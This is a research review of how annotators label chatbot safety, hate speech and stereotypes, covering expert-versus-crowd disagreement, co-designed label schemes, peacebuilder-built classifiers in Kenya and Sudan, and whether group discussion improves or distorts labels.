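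Gao and colleagues tried to avoid paying only for output. They did not pay participants for the first workshop, because they saw it as an introduction and because so many people had registered that payment would have been hard to arrange. In the second round, participants received $60 for the preparatory meeting and the workshop, and those who also ran a room received $100. For the individual work, everyone received $40, and people who labelled five or more articles received another $50 to $150.

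Someone who labelled one article therefore earned $40, while the person who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or just over $3 per article. This removes most of the incentive to rush, but it pays badly for long hours of work on distressing material. The researchers promised to pay annotators but didn't say how much, because they were still debating what would be fair. Participants' comments on the pay were mostly positive, though Gao and colleagues realise that unhappy people may have kept quiet. The researchers' universities had little experience of paying so many people in different countries. Some payments arrived late, and the researchers had to advance some of the money themselves.

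## What does discussion change in labels for safety and stereotypes?

Most of the evidence on how discussion changes safety labels is indirect. Researchers have compared experts with crowd workers, read annotators' written comments and inferred each annotator's unstated rules, but the annotators in these studies did not talk to each other. The results show where people disagree, and so which disagreements a discussion might settle. For language that demeans or stereotypes a group, one project tested discussion more directly. Its six annotators labelled posts about autism and discussed their answers after each round.

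### Experts and a crowd

Developers often check crowd workers' labels against "gold" labels from experts. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) examines how well the two match on chatbot safety. It uses DICES-350, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Trust-and-safety experts, who typically write guidelines for annotators and oversee safety tests, gave each conversation one label. A varied group of 123 crowd workers in the United States also rated every conversation, answering 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The researchers excluded 19 whose answers looked careless, which left 104.

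| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. It rated as safe 60% of the conversations that the experts called unsafe, and these made up nearly all of the disagreements. Chance-corrected agreement between individual workers and the experts was only 0.20. With 104 people voting, random mistakes should almost cancel out, so most of the gap must come from something the workers had in common.

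The experts and crowd workers differed partly because they looked for different things. The experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as ethnicity, 24.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the crowd workers. They cited bias about gender or sexuality 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.8%. The crowd workers more often objected to harmful advice, or to a chatbot tolerating abuse directed at it.

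In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are so scrawny. The chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts marked the conversation unsafe because it contained bias, but 70 of the 104 workers thought it was safe. In another, a user celebrating the Fourth of July offered to write the chatbot's name with a sparkler or a Catherine wheel. The experts marked this one unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, although fireworks laws differ between American states.

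Wang and colleagues argue that such differences reflect two kinds of expertise, so developers shouldn't assume workers are wrong whenever they disagree with the expert label. Experts know the company's policies and legal risks, while crowd workers know from experience how a remark affects people like them. The argument is most convincing for disagreements about company policy. Both groups cited policy about equally often, but largely for different conversations (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political content). Workers can hardly apply a rule they haven't been taught, and an expert's ruling that fireworks break the policy doesn't show whether the conversation would hurt anyone.

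The study offers less support for the idea that the crowd noticed harms the experts missed. When a chatbot responded cheerfully to a user who wanted to look for "the lynching tree", 71% of Black workers and 44% of white workers called the conversation unsafe. The experts agreed with most Black workers that it was unsafe. Across the whole dataset, ethnic groups differed little in how closely they matched the experts. Wang and colleagues had no information about who the experts were, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the experts' training rather than their backgrounds.

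### What annotators wrote in the comments

A comment box is an easy way to find out what annotators had in mind. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), studied 5,372 comments on 1,000 images that AI systems generated from prompts designed to produce harmful pictures. Each of the 637 annotators rated about 50 images, judging how harmful each image was to themselves and to other people, and whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent. They could also leave comments.

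Many comments described harms that didn't fit those categories. Distorted faces and misplaced limbs frightened or disgusted people, even when the picture showed nothing violent. Some annotators worried that an image would bring back a trauma for others, such as women who had been harassed at work. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these were about violent images, but the next largest share were about images that annotators had marked as harmless.

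Annotators also disagreed about what they were rating. Their instructions were to concentrate on the image, but some judged the prompt as well, and several wrote that a racist prompt had produced an innocent picture. One person called a distorted face a harmless fault, while another thought a different distorted face showed pain. Nudity sometimes seemed to distract people from a stereotype in the same image, so an annotator who chose the label "sexually explicit" might still have seen bias.

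The form didn't specify who the "other people" were. On average, every demographic group rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, but the gap was larger for white annotators (0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4) than for Black annotators (0.14). For one image whose prompt involved the n-word, all the Black annotators chose "safe" and everyone else chose "unsafe". Perhaps the other annotators were trying to protect Black viewers and misjudged what those viewers would mind. Only about 32 people rated each image, so probably few of them were Black.

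The comments don't represent all annotators equally. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, together accounting for at least 35% of the total. Not every comment describes a harm, either. The one in the paper's title, "just a strange pic", could mean only that the picture was odd. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to detect moral themes, and found that annotators agreed less on images whose comments involved purity, a theme linked to disgust. This finding is weak because the model recognised purity poorly in a test on labelled posts, with an F1 score of 0.24.

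Many of the gaps are simple to fix. A developer could ask annotators separate questions about the prompt, the image and any distortion, and let them name a main concern and a second one. Comments that nobody can interpret without asking the writer are harder to handle, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to ask follow-up questions.

### Working out unstated rules from labels

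Comments also take time to write, and people are often wrong about how they reached a decision. For these reasons, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer an annotator's rules from the labels alone. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model helps to draw up a list of concepts, such as "mention of a weapon" or "the chatbot changes the subject". Software then marks which concepts each text contains.
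2. An algorithm finds a short set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels as well as possible. A rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". The text counts as safe unless at least one rule applies.
3. The researchers compare two sets of rules, for example an annotator's and the experts', and examine the rules that appear in only one.

In a test with a known answer, researchers told a language model to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and then as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The inferred rules correctly relied on drugs for Alice and weapons for Bob. When five language models acted as annotators, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of their labels on new texts.

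Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the crowd workers in DICES-350 and described three sources of disagreement. One was that some workers had apparently misread the task. They were supposed to rate only the chatbot's reply, but they marked conversations unsafe when the user was abusive and the reply was harmless.

Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy. Some workers thought a chatbot should refuse or correct a prejudiced user rather than just change the subject. Some objected to follow-up questions because they invite the user to continue.

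The third source of disagreement was a difference in values between groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot spoke warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older workers were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. Workers with a university education called this unsafe, while those with at most a high school education called it safe.

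The algorithm finds the rules, but people decide which of the three explanations fits. A worker who marks a polite reply to an abusive user as unsafe may have misread the task, or may believe that a chatbot should end such a conversation. The disagreement about tea could just as easily come from different beliefs about coughs as from different values. Oesterling and colleagues concede that unclear policy and differing values often overlap, and that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. They also tested its accuracy for individual annotators by using language models as the annotators, and these may follow simple rules more consistently than people do.

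The experts' labels are an awkward standard for this comparison, because the experts may not have followed one rule either. In an example from Oesterling and colleagues, a worker objected to a chatbot's follow-up question that the experts had marked safe. But when the chatbot answered the remark about scrawny Asian people with a question, the experts marked that reply unsafe. There may be a good reason for the difference, but annotators would need to know it.

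Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a system flags whatever any group finds harmful. This would help a minority that sees a danger others miss, but not the Black annotators who found the image from the n-word prompt safe, because rules in this method can only label a text unsafe.

### Which of these disagreements could people talk through?

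Reminding annotators to rate only the last reply would correct most of the labels caused by misreading the instruction, with little need for discussion. However, annotators would probably notice the problem sooner if they compared a few early answers.

Crowd workers won't resolve the fireworks case by talking among themselves, either. Someone who knows the company's policy has to tell them whether fireworks are regulated goods, just as the requester in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment had to tell workers that wolves counted as dogs. But if the experts joined the discussion, workers could ask why the policy covers a harmless celebration, and the company might decide that it shouldn't.

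A chatbot's follow-up questions are a better subject for discussion. One annotator can argue that a question gives the user a chance to explain, and another that it encourages more insults. They could then write a rule that allows questions about an unclear request but not questions that prolong an attack on a group. The chatbot in DICES-350 often answered with questions, so this one rule would settle many labels.

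The disagreement about tea might be partly factual, and a doctor could help with that part. If people still differ about how much medical advice a chatbot should give, they could at best reach what Gao and colleagues call a tactical consensus, for instance that an app for healthy adults may suggest home remedies. A developer who needs to know how different users feel about such advice should also keep the individual answers.

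For the image from the n-word prompt, it first has to be decided whose harm the label should record. If the label should record harm to Black viewers, a discussion would let the other annotators hear that the Black annotators didn't mind the image. The Black annotators could still lose a vote held after the discussion if they were outnumbered.

### Asking for reasons without a group

Annotators might uncover some of these reasons just by examining their own answers more closely. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call reflexive annotating, in which each person works alone and considers how their background affects their judgement.

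Thirty crowd workers first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each one with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and explained their reasoning.

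The parts of their identity that workers considered relevant changed with the text. One Black woman chose gender for the job advertisement, because it mentioned a male-dominated executive team, and ethnicity for the beauty advertisement, because she thought it treated darker skin as inferior. A list of her demographic details would not have shown this. Another worker rated the job advertisement "very fair" but later noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly.

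Other answers were hard to use. One worker's whole explanation was "Women". Another wrote only that the beauty advertisement used the word "exclusive", without saying whether she objected to it. A third attached "gender" to a comment that was mainly about people on low incomes. In a conversation, somebody could have asked the workers what they meant. Arzberger and colleagues had to arrange interviews, and only five of the 30 workers took part. One of the five said she approved of a passage but hadn't written that down because she thought it was obvious.

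The method is also slow and can be upsetting. Workers took 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to £4.80 for labels on two texts. One found it emotional to recall his childhood, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Some found it easier to write about such things alone at a computer, and might have been less open in a group.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that thinking about identity changed anyone's judgement. Workers might have noticed the language requirement on any second reading. The task also asked them to explain their answers through their identity, so it isn't surprising that they did.

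Oesterling and colleagues' doubt about self-reported reasons applies both here and to discussion. If people don't know why they chose a label, they may be making up their explanations afterwards. This is a serious problem for anyone modelling how annotators think. It matters less to a team trying to choose the right label, because the point about bilingual applicants is a good one whether or not it influenced the worker's first rating.

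### How existing datasets define a stereotype

Defining stereotypes is a particular problem. In *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) compare 15 datasets from 2020 to 2024. Six are entirely in English, and most of the others are in Italian, Spanish or French.

Researchers have built stereotype datasets in two main ways. Some write the examples themselves. HONEST has 420 hand-written sentences about gender in each of its languages, and CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Others collect existing text and label it. StereoImmigrants has 3,635 sentences from speeches in the Spanish parliament, and Queereotypes has 6,315 Italian social media texts about LGBTQIA+ people. Researchers who write their own examples have to decide what a stereotype is before they start. Those who use existing text leave much of that decision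 to the annotators, who have to label sentences that nobody had in mind when writing the definition.

Some label schemes help with this by splitting the question into parts. StereoHoax, a collection of tweets about immigrants in three languages, has separate labels for whether a stereotype is implicit and whether it depends on context. Those labels would suit the post about the Roma family and the shed. A 2024 competition using DETESTS-Dis, a Spanish dataset, took a more perspectivist approach, in which teams were asked to learn from annotators' disagreements.

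Cignarella and colleagues define stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations that give people fixed characteristics because of their group. Their definition includes flattering generalisations, such as "Asian people are good at maths", which some annotators would not count as stereotypes. Such differences have affected prominent datasets. A 2021 audit by Blodgett and colleagues, which Cignarella and colleagues cite, found ambiguous definitions and questionable assumptions in four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

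### Discussing labels for anti-autistic language

A team can look for such ambiguities while it is still labelling. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes six annotators who did this with sentences about autism from Twitter and Reddit. An autistic researcher led the project, and four of the annotators were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and other differences in how people think. Most were graduate students, and all had received training about autism.

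After each round, the annotators discussed the sentences they had disagreed on most. The researchers then revised the task in response to the discussion and supplied new sentences for the next round. The annotators didn't see their agreement scores, so they had less reason to aim for higher ones. In the table, "ableist" means prejudiced against disabled people.

| Stage | Labels or method |
|---|---|
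| Round 1 | Explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist or not ableist |
| Round 2 | The same, plus "unrelated" |
| Round 3 | Separate labels for ableist and anti-autistic language, each explicit or implicit |
| Round 4 | Anti-autistic, not anti-autistic or unrelated |
| Round 5 | Annotators answer set questions, and a hidden formula gives a score |
| Round 6 | Annotators choose the more ableist of two sentences |
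| Co-design session | Annotators relabel sentences in pairs and design their own scheme |

The annotators' own scheme had two labels, anti-autistic or not. In early rounds they had asked for more categories, hoping narrower ones would be easier to apply. But they struggled to separate ableist from anti-autistic language, and concluded that a sentence's target mattered more to them than how openly it expressed prejudice.

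Chance-corrected agreement was −0.3 in the first round, worse than random answers would produce. It rose to 0.2 in the second, changed little in the third and later reached a level that Rizvi calls moderate. Agreement was highest with the two-label scheme and lowest with comparing pairs of sentences, which also took twice as long as using a scale. Rizvi converted the answers from every round to "ableist" or "not ableist" before calculating agreement, so the improvement isn't simply the result of having fewer labels.

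It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from discussion. No second group used the revised labels without discussing them, and the six annotators were also gaining practice. Clearer definitions alone can raise agreement, as they seem to have done in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' early studies. The sentences also changed between rounds, and some sets may have been easier.

The discussions were useful for finding out what had gone wrong. More than half of the difficult sentences lacked context. In one, the writer told readers not to feel bad if they had never "handled" an autistic child, and the annotators couldn't tell whether the writer was being sarcastic or quoting someone. Another mentioned a state insurance bill that the annotators had to look up. More discussion wouldn't have supplied the missing facts. Rizvi recommends showing annotators the surrounding conversation,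 and a later dataset from the same project, AUTALIC, includes the sentences before and after each example.

The simpler scheme also loses some distinctions. The annotators decided that sentences needing more context should count as "not anti-autistic", so a possibly sarcastic remark gets the same label as a harmless one. A slur gets the same label as a description of autism as a disease, so a platform that wants to remove slurs but keep medical language couldn't use these labels. The team could have kept the two labels for training and stored the annotators' doubts in a separate field.

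Working together also changed how severely the annotators judged some sentences. In the third round, half of them had labelled certain sentences ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident about choosing "not ableist" in the group, and often chose "unrelated" instead. They may have learned from each other or been reluctant to appear tolerant of prejudice, but the project can't distinguish between these explanations.

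In one case the reason for a change is clear. A sentence in the style of a psychology paper described young autistic children's "atypical response" to other people's fear. The annotators first labelled it implicitly ableist, but changed this to explicitly ableist after the discussions because they had come to see "atypical" as implying that there is one normal kind of brain. Many psychologists would reject both labels. The project's written definitions put most clinical language under "implicit", so a new annotator who had read only the guidelines would probably not have chosen "explicit".

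The annotators asked for a way to change their earlier labels. As in the ALTO project, replacing them would make the dataset more consistent but hide how people's interpretations had changed.

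## Do jointly made labels produce better classifiers?

No experiment seems to have shown yet that a classifier works better because people discussed its training labels. The closest evidence comes from Kenya and Sudan, where people who work to prevent conflict helped build software that flags divisive posts. Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) that this participation improved the classifiers. But the project introduced several other changes along with discussion, and its results were better in Sudan than in Kenya.

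### Part vote, part discussion

Six people took part in Kenya and five in Sudan, including government staff, journalists, activists and a human rights investigator. Each group first chose what its classifier should find. The Sudanese group chose hate speech, and the Kenyan group chose "attitude polarisation". *Polarization Footprint Method* (Puig Larrauri, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) defines attitude polarisation by five kinds of language about another group: negative stereotypes, dehumanisation, vilification, calls to violence, and deindividuation, which means treating members of a group as interchangeable.

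The groups then labelled posts in rounds:

1. At least three annotators labelled each post separately as 0 (not polarising or hateful), 1 (potentially) or 2 (definitely). They also ticked the kinds of language they saw, and could mark a post for review.
2. When a post came out as polarising or hateful, the rest of the group checked it too.
3. If two labels had equal numbers of votes, the post got the lower one.
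4. The researchers calculated how much annotators disagreed on each post. The group discussed the posts with the most disagreement, and those marked for review, in online meetings and updated the labels. Some posts went into a later round for fresh labels.

Cheboi and colleagues advise against settling disagreements by majority vote, but their own procedure combines discussion with voting: they count votes for any post that doesn't reach a meeting. They don't report how many posts were discussed or how many labels changed.

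If all six Kenyan annotators saw a post and split three to three between "potentially" and "not", the tie rule made the stored label "not". This suited the project the posts came from, which was meant to measure how common polarising language is on different platforms, because Puig Larrauri and colleagues wanted a minimum figure that they could defend. The rule is less suitable for an early-warning tool, because the classifier learns to treat a post as harmless even when it worried half the experts.

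*Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), which describes a dataset of Amharic tweets, uses the opposite rule. When two labels have two votes each, "hateful" takes priority over every other label. The same split of votes can therefore produce opposite ground truths in the two projects.

The wider review of positive posts can catch false alarms, but a post that the first annotators all thought harmless gets no second look unless one of them marks it. Some of these posts are hateful. In Sudan, for example, an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" had come to be used in ethnic hate speech, and a native speaker who wasn't following the online argument closely could easily miss it.

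Labels that annotators agree on are still worth checking. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about anxiety, two researchers reviewed all 1,000 labels against the guidelines, including the 511 that two annotators had agreed on. They changed 120 of those 511 (23.5%), and made 57 of these changes to apply a single rule about news reports.

### Scoring a search for rare posts

Cheboi and colleagues took random samples of posts and set aside about half of each for testing. For scoring, they combined "potentially" and "definitely" into one positive class.

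| | Training posts | Of which positive | Test posts | Of which positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5,653 | 70 | 4,980 | 64 |
| Sudan | 4,101 | 349 | 4,645 | 355 |

With so few positive posts, plain accuracy is almost useless. A program that called every Kenyan test post harmless would be right 98.7% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are really positive, and recall is the share of positive posts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

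F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the positive posts and one for all the others, so it can be low even when accuracy is high. After one pass through the training data, the Sudan classifier labelled every post harmless. Its accuracy was 92.5%, but its macro F1 was only 0.48, the average of about 0.96 for harmless posts and 0 for hateful ones. After five passes, accuracy had fallen to 92.0%, but macro F1 had risen to 0.66 because the classifier had begun to find some hate speech.

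Macro F1 can make a classifier look better than it is, since half the score comes from the easy class. A value near 0.5 may mean that the classifier finds no examples of the other class.

### Better in Sudan, worse in Kenya

Cheboi and colleagues built their classifiers from BERT-type language models, which are small by today's standards. They compared these classifiers with existing tools on the same test posts.

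| Test | Classifier | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Trained on the group's labels | 42.5% | 38.8% | 0.673 |
| Sudan | Best generic Arabic model | 28.9% | 26.3% | 0.606 |
| Sudan | Second generic Arabic model | 22.5% | 24.1% | 0.589 |
| Sudan | Keyword search | 13.1% | 9.9% | 0.527 |
| Kenya | Trained on the group's labels | 37.0% | 15.6% | 0.606 |
| Kenya | Best existing polarisation model | 24.4% | 32.8% | 0.635 |
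| Kenya | Second existing polarisation model | 6.5% | 57.8% | 0.528 |

In Sudan, the new classifier found about 138 of the 355 hateful posts. The best generic model found about 93, and the peacebuilders' previous keyword search found about 35. This is a large practical improvement for the peacebuilders, although the new classifier still missed about six in ten hateful posts.

Cheboi and colleagues write that "the numerical differences are not significant", but they don't describe a statistical test. This may be too cautious for Sudan, where the gap of 45 posts out of 355 is larger than luck in the choice of test posts would usually produce. The new classifier is probably better at matching this group's labels. However, the researchers trained several versions and kept the one with the best scores. If they compared the versions on the test posts, the chosen version's score is somewhat too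 high.

The Kenyan results are uncertain because the test included only 64 positive posts, so each one changes recall by 1.6 percentage points. The published rates imply that the new classifier flagged 27 posts, 10 of them correctly, while the best existing model flagged 86, 21 of them correctly. The new classifier's true recall could plausibly be between 9% and 26%, and the existing model's between 23% and 45%.

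Which classifier is better also depends on how people use it. A classifier gives each post a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it flags the post. The Kenyan classifier flagged fewer posts than the existing model, and a larger share of its flags were correct. A small team that reads every flagged post might still prefer the existing model, since it would find 11 more real cases by reading 59 more posts.

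The shortage of training examples probably explains much of the Kenyan result. The classifier saw about 80 harmless posts for every polarising one, so it could avoid most training errors by nearly always answering "no". The 70 polarising posts also had to cover five kinds of language. If each post contained only one kind, the classifier had an average of 14 examples of each, which is very few for learning how Kenyans vilify or stereotype one another.

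More discussion wouldn't have solved the Kenyan group's shortage of positive examples. To collect as many as the Sudanese group, it would have had to label about 28,000 random posts. Searching for training posts that are likely to be polarising, and keeping the random sample for the test, would take less labelling.

### The same people made the training and test labels

Cheboi and colleagues conclude that the peacebuilders' participation "contributes meaningfully to model quality". The main problem is that the evaluation is partly circular, because the same people labelled both the training posts and the test posts, using the same definitions and tie rule. Unlike the generic models, which had learned other people's conventions, the new classifiers had a chance to learn the group's own.

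Two classifiers could handle Sudanese Arabic equally well but be trained on different labels, one set treating tied votes as harmless and the other treating them as hateful. Each classifier would outscore the other on test posts labelled under its own rule, so neither test would show which is better at finding hate speech.

A circular test is still useful if the aim is to reproduce the judgement of these Sudanese peacebuilders on posts they haven't read. Their own labels are then the right standard, and the Sudan classifier matches them better than the alternatives do. The Kenyan result is a bigger problem for the argument for participation, because the group's classifier was also tested against the group's own labels and still scored lower than a model made elsewhere.

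Test labels from outsiders can put a classifier trained on jointly made labels at an unfair disadvantage. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) describes an earlier Kenyan project in which annotators disagreed about posts attacking the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin. The label scheme offered "ethnic minorities" and "indigenous groups" as targets, but the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were in power. After several discussions, the annotators agreed on a new label, "large ethnic groups". A classifier that learned this label would score lower on a test that used the old scheme, even though the new label describes Kenyan politics better.

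The comparison also can't show which part of the process helped. Unlike the generic Arabic models, the Sudan classifier had training posts about the same war, annotators who knew the local language, a definition written for the purpose and labels that people had partly discussed. Any of these could have raised its score. The same five people might have produced an equally good classifier by labelling the posts separately and never meeting, but Cheboi and colleagues didn't train a classifier on such labels.

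No one could fully reconstruct those labels from the project's records either, because the meetings took place between rounds. When annotators labelled a post alone in a later round, they already knew what the group had said about earlier posts.

In interviews, the participants consistently ranked the discussions among the most valuable parts of the project. They said that having to explain a label exposed how a person's job and experience shape their reading of a post. This is good evidence that they learned from each other, but not that the discussions improved the classifier. Several said they didn't really know how the software used their labels, because they had little contact with the data scientists who trained it.

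### Seven experts on the Tigray war

A 2025 study of another conflict, the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, northern Ethiopia, gives a better idea of how far discussion can change labels. Munir and colleagues took their figure of 71% disagreement over hate speech from this study, which was by the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities. The researchers collected 5.5 million Twitter posts by keyword search. Seven experts, including journalists, activists and a former content moderator, labelled a small sample using a codebook based on the platform's own rules.

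According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms "failed to adequately moderate genocidal content" during Tigray war*, the experts labelled 340 posts over four months and met five times. They recorded the reason for each disagreement and decided on the final labels after discussion. One Amharic post said "Clean the cockroaches". To recognise it as a call for genocide, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly described Tigrayans as cockroaches. An annotator who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout didn't know this, but another, who lived abroad and had been archiving harmful posts, quickly recognised the call for genocide.

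Recruiting the people closest to events may not be enough. In this example, the blackout had kept the annotator in Tigray from seeing the posts that explained the insult, and discussion let the two experts combine what they knew.

Disagreement fell from 71% to 40%, but the published summaries don't make clear what the 40% measures. Iyer (2025) writes in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* that the rate dropped after the meetings, which could mean that the experts still disagreed about 40% of the posts after discussing them. Ali (2026), the study's first author, writes in the essay *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that disagreement fell "through five rounds of deliberation", which could mean that the experts' separate answers to new posts had become more alike by the later rounds.

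The second reading fits better with the statement that the experts settled on final labels after discussion. It would also be more encouraging for anyone training a classifier, because it would mean that people applied what they learned from one batch of posts to the next. But as in Rizvi's project, practice and a change of posts might explain part of the fall. On either reading, 40% is still a lot of disagreement, and Iyer reports that the experts struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising.

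Of the labels a majority vote would have produced, 51% differed from those the experts reached in their meetings. Classifiers trained on the two sets would learn quite different things. Iyer notes that one annotator sometimes convinced the others, which a vote on the original answers can't reflect.

The difference doesn't show that the discussed labels were better. Outside evidence could help decide which label is right for a few posts. For example, the experts labelled a post with the hashtag "#FakeAxumMassacre" as denial of a violent event, and survivors' accounts and investigations by human rights groups confirm that the massacre took place. But outside evidence can't settle how harsh a metaphor has to be before it dehumanises people.

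### Voted labels against soft labels

Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo have at least compared training on majority votes with training on soft labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, they trained a BERT classifier on each kind of label, using HateXplain, a dataset that distinguishes hateful posts from merely offensive ones. Both classifiers were right about 80% of the time on posts that annotators agreed on, and about 58% on posts they disagreed on.

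Soft labels thus did little to close the gap on disputed posts. This is weak evidence against them because accuracy is measured against one correct answer per post, and annotators had given these posts more than one. Muhumuza and colleagues also found that 42.6% of disagreement was over whether posts were "hateful" or "offensive". They attribute this disagreement to different values about where hate begins. Some of it might instead come from a vague definition, but the study included no labels made through discussion, which could have helped distinguish the two causes.

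### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would need the same annotators to label the same posts before and after talking. All the separate answers would have to be in before the first meeting, so that no discussion could influence them. After the meetings, the annotators would answer again in private. The two sets of answers, each combined in two ways, would give four sets of training labels:

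| | Majority vote | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before discussion | Set A | Set B |
| Answers after discussion | Set C | Set D |

Two of five annotators first marked the post about the Roma family and the shed as harmful, so it would be "not harmful" in set A and 40% harmful in set B. Suppose that in the discussion someone explains the stereotype and the tired annotator rereads the post. If the two annotators who had missed the point change their answers, but the one who reads "attacks" strictly does not, the post becomes "harmful" in set C and 80% harmful in set D.

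The researchers would then train the same model on each set of labels, using the same posts and settings. They should repeat the training several times, because a model that learns from few positive examples can vary between runs. They should also choose each classifier's cut-off on separate posts, to avoid a comparison like the one in Kenya, where one model flagged three times as many posts as the other.

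Comparing set A with set C would show how answers changed between the two rounds, but some of that change might come from reading the posts twice. A similar group of annotators should therefore reread the same posts without discussing them, as some crowd workers did in Schaekermann and colleagues' 2018 experiment.

The test labels should come from other people with comparable local knowledge who haven't seen the first group's answers. *Beyond the Keyword* shows the risk of using the same people throughout. One researcher proposed all the final labels and a second checked them. The paper warns that the proposals may have influenced the checks and that the pair's interpretation of the rules may have gradually changed.

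The way an independent group labels the test posts may also affect the result. If its members only vote, the test may favour classifiers trained on votes, and if they discuss every post, it may favour classifiers trained on discussed labels. The fairest solution is to collect both kinds of test label and report both scores. If the classifier trained on set C beats the one trained on set A on both, it has probably learned something from the discussed labels that people outside the original group also recognise. If it wins only on labels from the original group, discussion may only have made that group's habits easier to predict.

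Both groups should start with the same written definition to keep the comparison fair. But this excludes one of the main benefits that supporters claim for discussion, a better definition. To test that benefit, new annotators who hadn't attended the first group's meetings could label the posts using the rules that group wrote, much as Chen and Zhang arranged for their Wikipedia comments.

The test would also have to be much larger than the Kenyan one. Researchers would need roughly 400 positive test posts to distinguish reliably between a classifier that finds 40% of positive posts and one that finds 50%. They would need somewhat fewer if the two classifiers tend to find the same posts. At the Kenyan rate of positive posts, finding 400 would mean labelling about 31,000 random posts.

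Finally, discussion takes time that annotators could spend labelling more posts. The experiment should therefore include a classifier trained on a larger number of posts that annotators labelled separately in the same total hours. A team with only 70 positive examples might well gain more from a few hundred new ones than from carefully discussing those it has.

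## When does discussion distort judgement?

Majority voting works best when annotators' errors are independent, but discussion can spread one annotator's error to the whole group. Discussion can also make the group's views more extreme or give the most senior person's view too much weight.

### Losing independence

People sometimes repeat an answer they can see is wrong. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. Normally they made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer, the error rate rose to 36.8%, as Cass Sunstein (1999) recounts in *The Law of Group Polarization*.

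In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a much milder influence. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for estimates close to the truth. The students never spoke to each other. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's separate estimates, or nothing.

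When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The students nevertheless became more confident. A piece of arithmetic called the diversity prediction theorem shows how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 120 and 150. Their average is 105, because the high and low guesses nearly cancel out. The squared error of that average is 25, which equals the individuals' average squared error (1,150) minus the variance of their guesses (1,125). Now suppose they see each other's answers and change their guesses to 102, 104, 106 and 108. Each person is closer to the truth, but the average is still 105. The true answer now lies outside the range of guesses, and anyone who consults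 this group will hear four similar answers and probably trust them too much.

The Zurich experiment is weaker evidence about discussion because the students saw numbers without reasons. The averages could also mislead them, since a few enormous guesses pulled the average first estimate of murders up to 838, when the true figure was 198 and the median guess was 170. But estimates also converged when students saw every individual answer.

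Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, did let people exchange reasons. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, chatted online about each one for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and answered again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. But these figures measure individual accuracy, which can improve even when the group's average does not, as happened with the four guessers.

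*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment that measured the average directly. At a public event, 5,180 people worked alone to answer eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, after which everyone answered all eight again alone.

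The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain this improvement, because combined estimates improved by less than 3% on questions people hadn't discussed. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments.

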